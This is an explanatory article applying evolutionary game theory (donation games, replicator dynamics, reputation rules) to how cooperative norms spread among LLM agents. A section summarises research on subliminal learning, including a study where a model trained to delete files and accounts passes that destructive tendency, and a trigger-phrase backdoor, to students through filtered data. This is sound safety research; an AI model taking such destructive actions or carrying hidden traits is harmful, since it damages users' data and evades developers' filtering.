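# Evolutionary game theory and the cultural evolution of norms in populations of AI agents

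## Games, selection and social norms: the background

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviors spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what others in the population do. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight. Economists, anthropologists and philosophers later used it to study customs and institutions, which people pass on by teaching and imitation. Change in what people pass on this way is called cultural evolution, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* includes norms among the things that change this way, along with beliefs, skills and languages.

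Much of the work concerns cooperation. Helpers give something up, so those who take help without giving any should do better and multiply. Yet people and many animals cooperate. The same problem now arises with AI agents. A language-model agent is a program that acts through a large language model, often with memory and tools, and many such agents may deal with one another on behalf of different users. Users copy the set-ups that work for other people, and developers replace the models that work badly, so some rules of conduct will spread among the agents and others will vanish. This section introduces a few games, one equation and some definitions needed to work out which rules will spread.

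In the founding paper of evolutionary game theory, *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why the males of many snake species wrestle each other without using their fangs. Their computer simulation showed that this restraint can benefit the individual animal, whereas the accepted explanation was that it benefits the species. They replaced the calculating player of classical game theory with an inherited strategy, and treated the payoff from a contest as a contribution to reproductive success. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) describe both a genetic reading of such models, in which successful types leave more offspring, and a cultural reading, in which individuals copy whoever is doing well, which requires very little reasoning.

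### The games

In the donation game a donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. (Some papers call it the donor game.) A donor who pays cooperates, and a donor who refuses defects. If two players each decide once whether to help the other, the payoffs to the player on the left are these:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
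| Defect | b | 0 |

A game is a prisoner's dilemma when defecting against a cooperator earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. *How Populations Cohere* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2007) treats the donation game as the special case in which all four payoffs depend only on c, the amount a cooperator gives up, and b, the amount the other player receives as a result. Defecting earns a player c more whatever the other player does, but two cooperators get b − c each while two defectors get nothing. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave language-model agents a version in which the donor chose how many units to give up and the recipient received twice that number, so b was always 2c.

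In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play the game over multiple rounds. After each round, another follows with probability w, so a match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten rounds if w is 0.9. The uncertain ending matters because if both players knew which round was the last, they could defect in it without fear of reprisal. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they could defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Vallinder and Hughes therefore did not tell their agents how many rounds to expect.

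The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of n players holds one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies the total contribution by a factor k and divides the result equally among all players, including the free riders who kept their unit. If m players contribute, each contributor ends the round with km/n and each free rider with km/n + 1. A player gets back only k/n from contributing a unit, so each player does better by keeping it whenever k is smaller than n, while the group gains from contributions whenever k is larger than 1. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set k at 2 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In a group of four, full cooperation gives each player 2 and full defection gives each player 1, but a lone defector among three contributors gets 2.5. In a group of 64, a contributor recovers about 3% of the contribution.

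### Why cooperators disappear

Suppose that a very large population plays the donation game, that partners meet at random, and that a share x of the population cooperates. Everyone has the same chance x of meeting a cooperator, so everyone collects bx on average. Cooperators also pay c. The average payoffs are:

- cooperators: bx − c
- defectors: bx
- the whole population: x(bx − c) + (1 − x)bx = (b − c)x

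Replicator dynamics is the equation by which strategies that earn more than average grow in share. In the form that Traulsen and Hauert give, a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to the share itself times the gap between the strategy's payoff and the population's average. For cooperators that gap is (bx − c) − (b − c)x, which simplifies to −c(1 − x). The equation is therefore

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

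The benefit b drops out because defectors receive as much help as cooperators, so a larger b raises both payoffs equally and the difference between them stays at c. The logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), therefore falls at the constant rate c. For the cooperating share x to fall from 90% to 10%, the odds must fall from 9 to 1/9, which takes 2 ln 9 / c. With c = 1, that is about 4.4 time units, whether b is 2 or 200. Over the same period, the average payoff drops from 0.9(b − c) to 0.1(b − c), so the population loses more when b is larger.

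The version of the equation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) divides by the population's average fitness, so cooperators decline more slowly when the benefit is large, but they still vanish. In a small population, defectors do slightly better than the equation implies, because cooperators cannot receive their own help. Under the payoffs in Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), defectors' advantage among N players is c + b/(N − 1). With twelve players, b = 2 and c = 1, it is 1.18 instead of 1.

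### Evolutionary stability

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Maynard Smith and Price made this exact. Write E(A, B) for the payoff of strategy A against strategy B. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, one of two things holds:

- E(S, S) > E(M, S), or
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

A rare newcomer meets almost only S-players, so it normally fails if it does worse against them than they do against one another. The second condition covers ties. A newcomer that does equally well can spread by luck until newcomers start to meet each other, so S resists it only if S-players then have the advantage. In the donation game, defection meets the first condition, since defectors get 0 from one another and a lone cooperator gets −c. Cooperation fails, since a defector among cooperators gets b and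 the cooperators get b − c.

Ties between strategies' payoffs matter a great deal for norms, and Maynard Smith and Price found one in their simulations. They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. Hawk, which always fights dangerously, averaged −19.5 against other Hawks, while Mouse, which runs from danger, averaged 19.5 against them, so Hawk was unstable. Hawks also did badly against Retaliator, which fights harmlessly unless its opponent escalates, and then hits back. But Mouse and Retaliator each averaged 29.0, both against each other and against their own kind. Where nobody attacks, the readiness to hit back doesn't affect payoffs, so selection doesn't stop Mice from spreading by chance. Once Mice exceed 7% of the population, a strategy that probes for weak opponents displaces Retaliator as the main type. Maynard Smith and Price still called Retaliator stable,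 although the tie means it doesn't meet the formal definition later in their paper.

### Repetition and tit-for-tat

Cooperation can survive in the repeated game because a player who defects now may lose the other player's help later. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A player who always defects gets b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists invasion by such defectors if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. If b is three times c, the chance of another round must exceed one third.

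The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the tit-for-tat strategy famous with two computer tournaments, the first in 1979. Fourteen programs entered the first and 63 entered the second. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat to both tournaments, and it won both.

Neither tournament allowed for errors. When two tit-for-tat players meet, a single mistaken defection starts a long series of alternating reprisals, and Nowak and Sigmund report that in the long run the pair earns no more than two players who choose their moves by coin toss. In 1989 they ran an evolutionary tournament with errors and mutation. Constant defectors took over first. Then a small cluster playing something close to tit-for-tat displaced them, and generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, soon replaced that cluster. (Nowak puts the chance of forgiveness at 1 − c/b, which is two thirds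 when b is three times c.) Unconditional cooperators then spread by drift among the generous players, much as Mouse can among Retaliators, and defectors could easily exploit them.

In a later set of simulations with more strategies, one called win-stay, lose-shift interrupted the cycle for long periods. Its players repeat their last move after a good payoff and change it after a bad one. Two such players recover from a mistake within two rounds. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, which prevents them from spreading by random drift. In the infinitely repeated game, it resists constant defectors only if b > 2c. The condition w > c/b is therefore a minimum, since it guarantees that tit-for-tat can resist constant defection but not that it can withstand errors or over-generous neighbours.

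### Norms and conventions

Repetition also changes the structure of the game. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each and two constant defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 3 and the tit-for-tat player loses 1. Each of the two strategies is therefore the better reply to itself. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, its players average 20x − (1 − x) and defectors average 3x, which are equal when x is 1/18. Tit-for-tat takes over if its share starts above roughly 6% and dies out if it starts below that. Traulsen and Hauert call such a case bistable, and games of this form coordination games.

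In the simplest coordination games, nobody is tempted to defect. Drivers do not much mind which side of the road they use so long as everyone uses the same one. A convention is a shared solution to such a problem, which each person follows because the others do. It need not be the best solution. If two people who both choose A get 2 each, two who both choose B get 1 each, and two who choose differently get nothing, then A spreads only where more than a third of the population already uses it. Below a third, B takes over, although everyone would be better off with A.

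A social norm is a shared rule about how to act, backed by the approval, disapproval or sanctions of others. While that backing lasts, a norm of helping can be as stable as a convention once the share of people following it passes a threshold. A convention such as driving on one side of the road would survive without police. But if people no longer lose anything by refusing help, they are back in the one-shot donation game, and cooperation among them decays at the rate c.

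### Chance in finite populations

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, but Vallinder and Hughes had twelve agents in each generation, and Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users. In populations of that size, chance can eliminate a strategy that earns more or let one that earns less take over. Researchers mostly model this randomness with one of two update rules.

The Moran process comes from population genetics. At each step it picks one individual with probability proportional to fitness, adds a copy of that individual, and removes another at random to keep the population size constant. Fitness is 1 − s + s × payoff, where s sets how much fitness depends on the game's payoff rather than on a fixed baseline.

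The Fermi rule is a model of payoff-biased imitation, in which people copy those who earn more with a probability that rises with the gap. It draws two individuals at random, a learner and a role model. The learner adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)),

where the gap is the role model's payoff minus the learner's, and β measures the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the learner tosses a coin. At β = 1 a learner who earns 1 less than the role model copies with a probability of 73%, and one who earns 1 more still copies with a probability of 27%. As β grows, the better earner's strategy wins nearly every comparison, however small the gap. Willis and colleagues used β = 1 for users who imitate one another's choice of AI model and instructions, and they scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1. The probability of copying therefore never leaves the range from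 27% to 73%, and a good deal of the imitation in their simulation is noise.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) contrasts the Moran process, which selects by fitness across the population, with the Fermi rule, which compares two players directly and lets the learner decline to copy the other. The Fermi rule responds only to the difference between payoffs, so in the donation game the size of the benefit b has no effect in a large population, just as in the replicator equation. In the Moran process, a larger b raises everyone's fitness, which makes the cost c a smaller fraction of it and weakens selection against cooperators.

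Theorists measure the role of luck by the fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy spreads to the whole population. If all strategies earn the same, this is 1/N in a population of N. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived a formula for the Fermi rule at any intensity of selection β. With 20 players, b = 2, c = 1 and payoffs averaged over encounters, a lone cooperator among defectors has a 1.4% chance of taking over at β = 0.1, compared with 5% if all strategies earned the same and 12% for a lone defector among cooperators. At β = 1, the cooperator's chance is about one in two billion. For large populations and small β, Traulsen and colleagues recover the replicator equation from the Fermi rule.

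### Inheritance by genes and by imitation

This mathematics does not depend on genes. Lewontin (1970), in *The units of selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass those differences in fitness to their offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory and offers new formulations.

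Vallinder and Hughes argue that language-model agents meet the three conditions for cultural evolution: variation, transmission and selection. The agents vary because they run on different underlying models and follow different prompts. Behaviour passes from an earlier model to a later one, or from one agent to another through the text they exchange. Selection occurs because users and companies keep the agents that do their tasks well. This is a persuasive case for expecting evolution, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation, since an agent can do its own user's task well at other people's expense.

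Cultural inheritance differs from genetic inheritance in several ways. People inherit their genes from their parents, but they can pick up a habit from a teacher, a rival or a stranger. Genes are discrete units copied with high fidelity, whereas an idea can change a good deal and still count as passed on. These changes may run in a consistent direction, which researchers call transmission bias. People also design and choose what they pass on, while genetic mutation is undirected. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution* describes cultural drift, random change in what people do, as the counterpart of genetic drift, and warns against seeing either kind of evolution as progress from lower to higher stages.

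### Five ways out

In a large population where strangers meet once, at random and with no record of the past, selection leads to defection, whether it works through genes or imitation. Cooperation needs what *Human cooperation* (2013) calls a mechanism: a structure in how individuals meet, earn payoffs and compete that can favour cooperators. Nowak's 2006 review lists five mechanisms and uses a simple model of each to give the condition under which cooperation can evolve. The list excludes punishment. Nowak grants that punishment can raise the level of cooperation, but every evolutionary model of it up to then had also needed some other mechanism, such as reputation or competition between groups.

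- Kin selection: donors help relatives, and the degree of relatedness must exceed c/b.
- Direct reciprocity: the same two individuals meet repeatedly, and the chance of another round must exceed c/b.
- Indirect reciprocity: helping earns a reputation that brings help from third parties, and the chance of knowing someone's reputation must exceed c/b.
- Network reciprocity: cooperators cluster among their neighbours, and b/c must exceed the average number of neighbours.
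- Group selection: groups of cooperators outgrow groups of defectors, and b/c must exceed 1 plus the maximum group size divided by the number of groups.

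## How a norm is passed on among AI agents

All five mechanisms depend on inheritance, which means that a successful strategy must produce more agents that behave the same way. Among AI agents, a norm can be passed on through a model's weights, text the model reads, or people who copy one another's agents. These routes differ in how exact the copies are, how fast they spread, and who decides which ones last.

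### The carriers

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network. They hold a model's general tendencies, including how readily it helps a stranger when it has no instructions about doing so. Copying weights means copying a file, so every copy starts out identical. Training a new model takes weeks or months, but once released, the model can bring the same tendencies to a very large number of conversations within a day. Developers do most of the selecting, because they choose which models to release and retire.

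A system prompt is text that a user or company places before every conversation. It can contain a norm, such as an instruction to donate half unless the recipient has refused others. Anyone can copy the text exactly in seconds, but this does not always copy the norm, because two models may act on the same words differently. The text can also change as it is passed on. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor-game experiment, for example, new agents read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. Users and companies select among prompts by keeping the ones that work.

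Many agents also have a memory in which they save notes after one task and load some of them before the next. A note that a certain partner failed to return a favor can turn a single experience into a lasting rule. The model usually writes the notes as a summary, which leaves out details and can reflect the model's own biases. Notes can be saved after every task, so memory is one of the fastest ways to pass on a norm. Selection occurs both when the model writes the notes and when software picks which ones to load. The norm stays with one agent unless somebody copies its memory.

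Agents can pass written advice to one another through shared files and message boards. One post can reach hundreds of agents within minutes, and those agents may run on different models and work for different users. They all read the same words, but each can follow the advice, adapt it or ignore it. If the board ranks posts by the number of replies, advice can spread widely even when it has benefited nobody.

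Users also copy whole successful set-ups, including the model, system prompt, tools and settings. Willis and colleagues simulated this kind of payoff-biased imitation. It happens as often as people compare results, perhaps every few days or weeks. The copy may be exact, but users rarely know which part of a set-up made it successful. An instruction to donate very little can spread because it is in the same prompt as good advice on bookkeeping. Biologists call the genetic equivalent hitchhiking.

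The slowest way for a norm to spread is through training data. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. They collect this text from the web or have a teacher model write examples for a student model, which is called distillation. Training on these examples makes the student more likely to write similar text. Developers select the teacher and filter its text. If a norm could spread only through text about that norm, a careful filter would stop it.

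### Traits in unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that filtering a model's outputs can fail to stop a trait from passing to another model trained on them. In the main experiment, a teacher model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait, but a student model trained on the remaining numbers still came to prefer owls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers.

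Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student having the same starting weights. The teacher's preference slightly alters everything it writes, including its numbers. Training the student to reproduce those numbers moves its weights roughly toward the teacher's, so the student acquires the preference too. A student with different starting weights would learn to match the numbers through some other change. Accordingly, they found no transfer between independently initialized models.

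Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced subliminal learning inside two open models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student model learns a closely aligned shift. When they kept the prompt but removed that direction from the teacher's activity, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. A preference can therefore pass from one model's prompt into another model's weights without anyone copying the prompt.

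Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that freezes a model and trains a small addition to it. In their experiments, the transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it.

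In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) then obtained transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so transfer does not require LoRA. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table gives some of their results for number sequences. The middle column shows how many students named the teacher's favorite animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the last column shows by how much those students typically exceeded their own controls.

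| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A teacher model can pass a preference to a student built on a different base model, but when the student learns from number sequences, the effect is much weaker than with a shared base. When students learned instead from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In a related set of tests, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues mostly used small models and studied preferences for animals, trees and colors. Some of their strongest transfer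 between different models came after training so long that it damaged the student's command of language.

Filtering a teacher model's text by meaning does little to stop its traits from passing to a student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher wrote faithful paraphrases, and students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18 points when the text contradicted it. The copying is not exact, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can also strengthen similar traits in the student, particularly early in training.

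In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied how agents act, which is closer to a rule of conduct than a liking for dolphins is. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, gave it harmless tasks, and discarded every record that contained a word for deletion or named a destructive tool. They then trained student models on the remaining records and gave them ambiguous jobs, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

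Part of the increase came from the records' terse style, which taught students to act at once. Students whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions still reached 6.9%. Results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%. When the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model, the increase was 9 points instead of 34.

Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase. The teacher learned this condition, but its students inherited none of it. Many cooperative norms are also conditional, such as helping only those who help others. An unconditional preference can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data, but there is much less reason to think that reciprocity can. The failure may have a simpler cause, which is that this teacher saw destructive actions in only half of its training examples.

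### Learning as selection

Selection can take place inside a single model as well as between agents, prompts or models. Reinforcement learning makes a model's actions more likely if they earn a high reward. The competing variants are the actions the model might take, and an action's share of the population is the probability that the model chooses it.

The standard proof of this connection is that of Börgers and Sarin, in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997). They studied a very simple learner. Suppose that it helps with probability p, that payoffs run from 0 to 1, and that α is a small step size. After each round, the learner reinforces whatever it has just done:

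- if it helped and earned u, p rises by αu(1 − p)
- if it refused and earned u, p falls by αup

The learner helps in a share p of rounds and refuses in the rest. If helping earns u₁ on average and refusing earns u₂, the expected change in p is

p × αu₁(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αu₂p = αp(1 − p)(u₁ − u₂).

The learner's average payoff is ū = pu₁ + (1 − p)u₂, so (1 − p)(u₁ − u₂) equals u₁ − ū. The expected change is therefore αp(u₁ − ū), which is the replicator equation with α setting the speed.

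In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, payoffs run from −1 to 3. When they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, helping earns 0.25 less than refusing, whatever the partner does. With α = 0.01, the equation predicts that the probability of helping falls from 90% to 10% in about 1,760 rounds. The learner ends up refusing almost every time, as a population under selection would, without copying another agent or being replaced by one.

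Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the limits of the result. The match becomes exact only as the step size shrinks towards zero, and only over a fixed stretch of time. With larger steps, a learner that repeats a poor action by chance can become stuck with it, because no payoff is negative and so taking an action never makes it less likely. Other learning rules add terms to the equation. In one form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, continued exploration acts like mutation and pushes the learner towards using all actions equally.

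A similar equation describes some language model training. In a method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training favors those that score above the group's average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when the scores contain no errors, GRPO shifts probability from below-average to above-average types of answer, as in replicator dynamics. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related result for competing strategies within a model. This result is an approximation that holds for small updates and short stretches of training.

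The approximation weakens in neural networks. These usually give each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares policy gradient, the standard way of training such networks, with replicator dynamics. Policy gradient multiplies each change in an action's score by the action's current probability, p. With two actions, learning runs at 2p(1 − p) times the replicator speed. At p = 50% it is half as fast, and at p = 1% it is about 50 times slower. A model that has almost stopped helping will therefore be slow to resume, even after helping begins to bring a higher reward. The formula for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* contains the same extra factor.

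Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a guessing game where the opponent played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails afterwards, and the learner had a third action that always lost. Under policy gradient, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, but it stayed constant under a learning rule that matches replicator dynamics. To address this, they skipped the softmax step when computing the update, and the altered method adapted faster in several card games too. Large networks also differ from the simple learner, in which each action has only its own probability. They use the same weights in many situations, so training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it treats another.

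Opponents who are also learning cause a different problem, because the payoffs change while the learner adapts to them. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Under replicator dynamics, the probabilities of playing each move circle forever around one third each. The average reward stays at zero, so a chart of rewards looks the same as if learning had finished. Researchers have extended the work of Börgers and Sarin to other learning rules, but *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that these studies mainly cover one-shot games, in which actions affect payoffs but don't change the environment.

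When players meet repeatedly, learners can give weight to future rewards, which simple imitators cannot do. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyzed learners who multiply a reward by γ for each round they must wait for it. In the repeated donation game, win-stay, lose-shift is stable if γ exceeds c/(b − c), which is one half when b is three times c. Tit-for-tat is not stable for any γ, because a learner facing a tit-for-tat partner does better by always cooperating if γ exceeds c/b and by always defecting otherwise. So even if a norm survives imitation, agents may not learn it from their own experience.

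### Selection and transmission bias

A norm can become more common because agents who follow it leave more successors, or because successors change it as they take it over. The Price equation, named after the same George Price who wrote with Maynard Smith, separates the two. Let z be the share of its resources that an agent donates. Let w be the agent's number of successors divided by the population's average number, so that w itself averages 1. Let Δz be the difference between what the successors donate and what the agent donated. In the form used by Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the equation is

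change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The proof starts with the mean among successors, E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old mean, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Since w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

The covariance is the effect of selection. It is positive if generous agents leave more successors than others and negative if they leave fewer. E(w Δz) is the effect of transmission. It is the average change between an agent and its successors, weighted by how many successors the agent has. If people copy weights and prompts exactly and run them under the same conditions, Δz is zero and only selection can change the mean. When models summarize or rewrite a norm, Δz can be large, and if the changes tend in one direction, there is transmission bias.

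Suppose half the agents in a population donate 60% and half donate 40%, so the mean is 50%. Only the agents who donate 40% leave successors, two each. The successors read their predecessors' advice, rewrite it to recommend donating 15 percentage points more, and follow the new version.

| Agents | w | Δz | Successors donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, donating 60% | 0 | – | – |
| Half, donating 40% | 2 | +15 points | 55% |

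- Selection: E(wz) is ½ × 0 × 60 + ½ × 2 × 40 = 40, so the covariance is 40 − 50 = −10 points.
- Transmission: E(w Δz) is ½ × 2 × 15 = +15 points.
- Total: −10 + 15 = +5 points, which takes the mean from 50% to 55%.

Every generous agent disappeared without successors, but the average alone would suggest that generosity had helped agents succeed. In the next generation, all agents start by donating 55%, so selection has no differences to act on and the covariance is zero. If newcomers again add 15 points, donations rise to 70%. If a model keeps rewriting advice to favor larger donations, they can continue rising to their maximum even though selection has stopped.

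The equation is true by definition, as Frank stresses, so it cannot predict what will happen or identify causes. For example, the covariance is negative even if stingy agents leave more successors for a reason unrelated to their stinginess, such as better bookkeeping. Experimenters can investigate the causes by changing one part of the process at a time. If they choose the survivors at random, selection has no effect on average, so any steady trend must come from transmission. To isolate the effect of selection, they can prevent rewriting by making newcomers use the survivors' text word for word on the same model.

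## How reputation sustains cooperation

In a donation game between strangers, cooperators disappear because defectors receive just as much help. Reputation can prevent this if people direct help toward those who have helped others. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity" for this mechanism and regarded moral systems as examples of it. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) turned the idea into a model simple enough to solve.

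### Image scoring

The players in this model use image scoring: they judge each other only by whether they helped, regardless of who the recipient was. Every player starts with a score of zero, gains a point by helping and loses a point by refusing. Players differ in the minimum score a recipient must have before they will help. Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player who requires −5 helps everyone and one who requires +6 helps nobody.

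In one simulation, 100 players formed 125 donor-recipient pairs per generation, and each act of help gave the recipient ten times what the donor gave up. The same two players almost never met twice, so direct reciprocity could not operate. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every player helped only recipients with a reputation score of at least zero, the strictest requirement that still lets newcomers receive help.

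Nowak and Sigmund also solved a version with only two scores, good and bad, in which a player's score depends on that player's last decision as a donor. Discriminators help recipients with a good score and refuse those with a bad one. A donor knows the recipient's score with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator, and that over many rounds each player gives and receives equally often. For each turn as donor and each turn as recipient, the payoffs are:

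- discriminator: b − c, from always helping and always receiving help
- defector: b(1 − q), from never helping and receiving help only from donors who do not know the score

Defectors cannot invade if b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third, and a discriminator earns 2. If q is 0.5, a defector earns 1.5 and dies out. If q is 0.2, a defector earns 2.4 and spreads.

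Cooperation also requires long enough games, because defectors start with a good score and keep it until their first turn as donors. If each player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient in each round, the average number of rounds must exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c), which is five when q is 0.5. Discriminators must also be common, because nobody else rewards a good score. If they make up a share x of the population, a good score brings in xqb over many rounds, which must exceed c. At q = 0.5, discriminators must therefore make up more than two thirds of the population, whereas tit-for-tat needed only about 6% in the earlier example.

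Players are less likely to know each other's scores in a large population. In simulations where about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each decision, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Once discriminators are common, selection also favors those who trust strangers most, and a defector can keep exploiting that trust by changing names.

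### Why image scoring is fragile

A discriminator who refuses to help a defector gets a bad score. Leimar and Hammerstein objected in 2001 that players might therefore stop punishing defectors to protect their own scores. A player loses c by helping a bad recipient, but the good score it earns is worth qb at its next turn as a recipient. So whenever scores are known well enough to keep defectors out (qb > c), a player does better by helping defectors too. At q = 0.5, for example, the player gives up 1 to gain 1.5.

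Some of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations included players who helped anyone when their own score was low. Donors helped in 70% of interactions, but because discrimination was weaker, unconditional defection became the most common strategy.

Unconditional cooperators can undermine cooperation even when players aren't concerned about their scores. In a population without defectors, unconditional cooperators and discriminators earn the same because both help everyone. The share of unconditional cooperators can then grow by chance, as Mouse's can among Retaliators, until too few discriminators remain to deter defectors. In the long simulations, defectors then took over, discriminators later displaced them, and the cycle began again. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional cooperators.

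Frequent invasions by defectors can make cooperation safer. In a two-round game where everyone knows every score, with b = 3 and c = 1, defectors fail immediately if discriminators make up more than two thirds of a cooperative population. If the share of discriminators is between one half and two thirds, defectors spread at first by exploiting unconditional cooperators. As unconditional cooperators become rarer, discriminators drive out the defectors and end up with more than two thirds of the population. Defectors take over only if the share of discriminators is below one half. Repeated failed invasions keep it above that level, but during a long period without invasions it can drift below by chance.

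### Judging an act by its recipient

An assessment rule turns an observed act into a good or bad reputation. Under image scoring, observers treat all refusals alike. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden described a rule based on "standing", under which players lose their good standing if they refuse someone in good standing, but not if they refuse someone in bad standing. Theorists now often compare four rules, which differ only in how they treat a donor whose recipient has a bad reputation:

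| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not they help. Under stern judging, donors get a bad reputation for helping a defector, so unconditional cooperators lose their good reputation. Under simple standing, unconditional cooperators keep their good reputation, but they give up payoff to help defectors, whom others can refuse without penalty.

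*A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once errors occur, whereas standing can. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), donors who mean to help fail to do so 2% of the time, and observers assign the wrong reputation 2% of the time. At these rates, a donor who means to help a good recipient gets a good reputation with probability 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.961.

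Let g be the share of good reputations in a population of discriminators. Under image scoring, those who refuse a bad recipient get a good reputation only by mistake, so g settles where

g = 0.961g + 0.02(1 − g).

Discriminators help recipients with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones. If refusing a bad recipient gives them a bad reputation too, each bad reputation leads to others, and 34% of agents have good reputations at equilibrium. The shunning norm gives the same result. Under simple standing or stern judging, refusing a bad recipient earns a good reputation with probability 0.98, which raises the share to 96%.

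The evolutionary model in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) also lets players switch to helping everyone or nobody. When b was five times c and everyone agreed about reputations, average cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning.

The better rules require an observer to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did. People may not always take the recipient's reputation into account. *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) mentions two experiments in which people's behavior was compatible with image scoring.

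### The leading eight

An assessment rule can also depend on the donor's own reputation before the act. A good or bad donor can then help or refuse a good or bad recipient, which makes eight cases to judge. Each judgment can be good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. A donor's decision can depend on both players' reputations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 action rules and 4,096 combinations of the two kinds of rule.

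The biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched these combinations in papers of 2004 and 2006. They found eight, now called the leading eight, that maintain cooperation and resist invasion by defectors. All eight agree on these judgments:

- A donor who helps a good recipient becomes good, whatever the donor's reputation was.
- A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.

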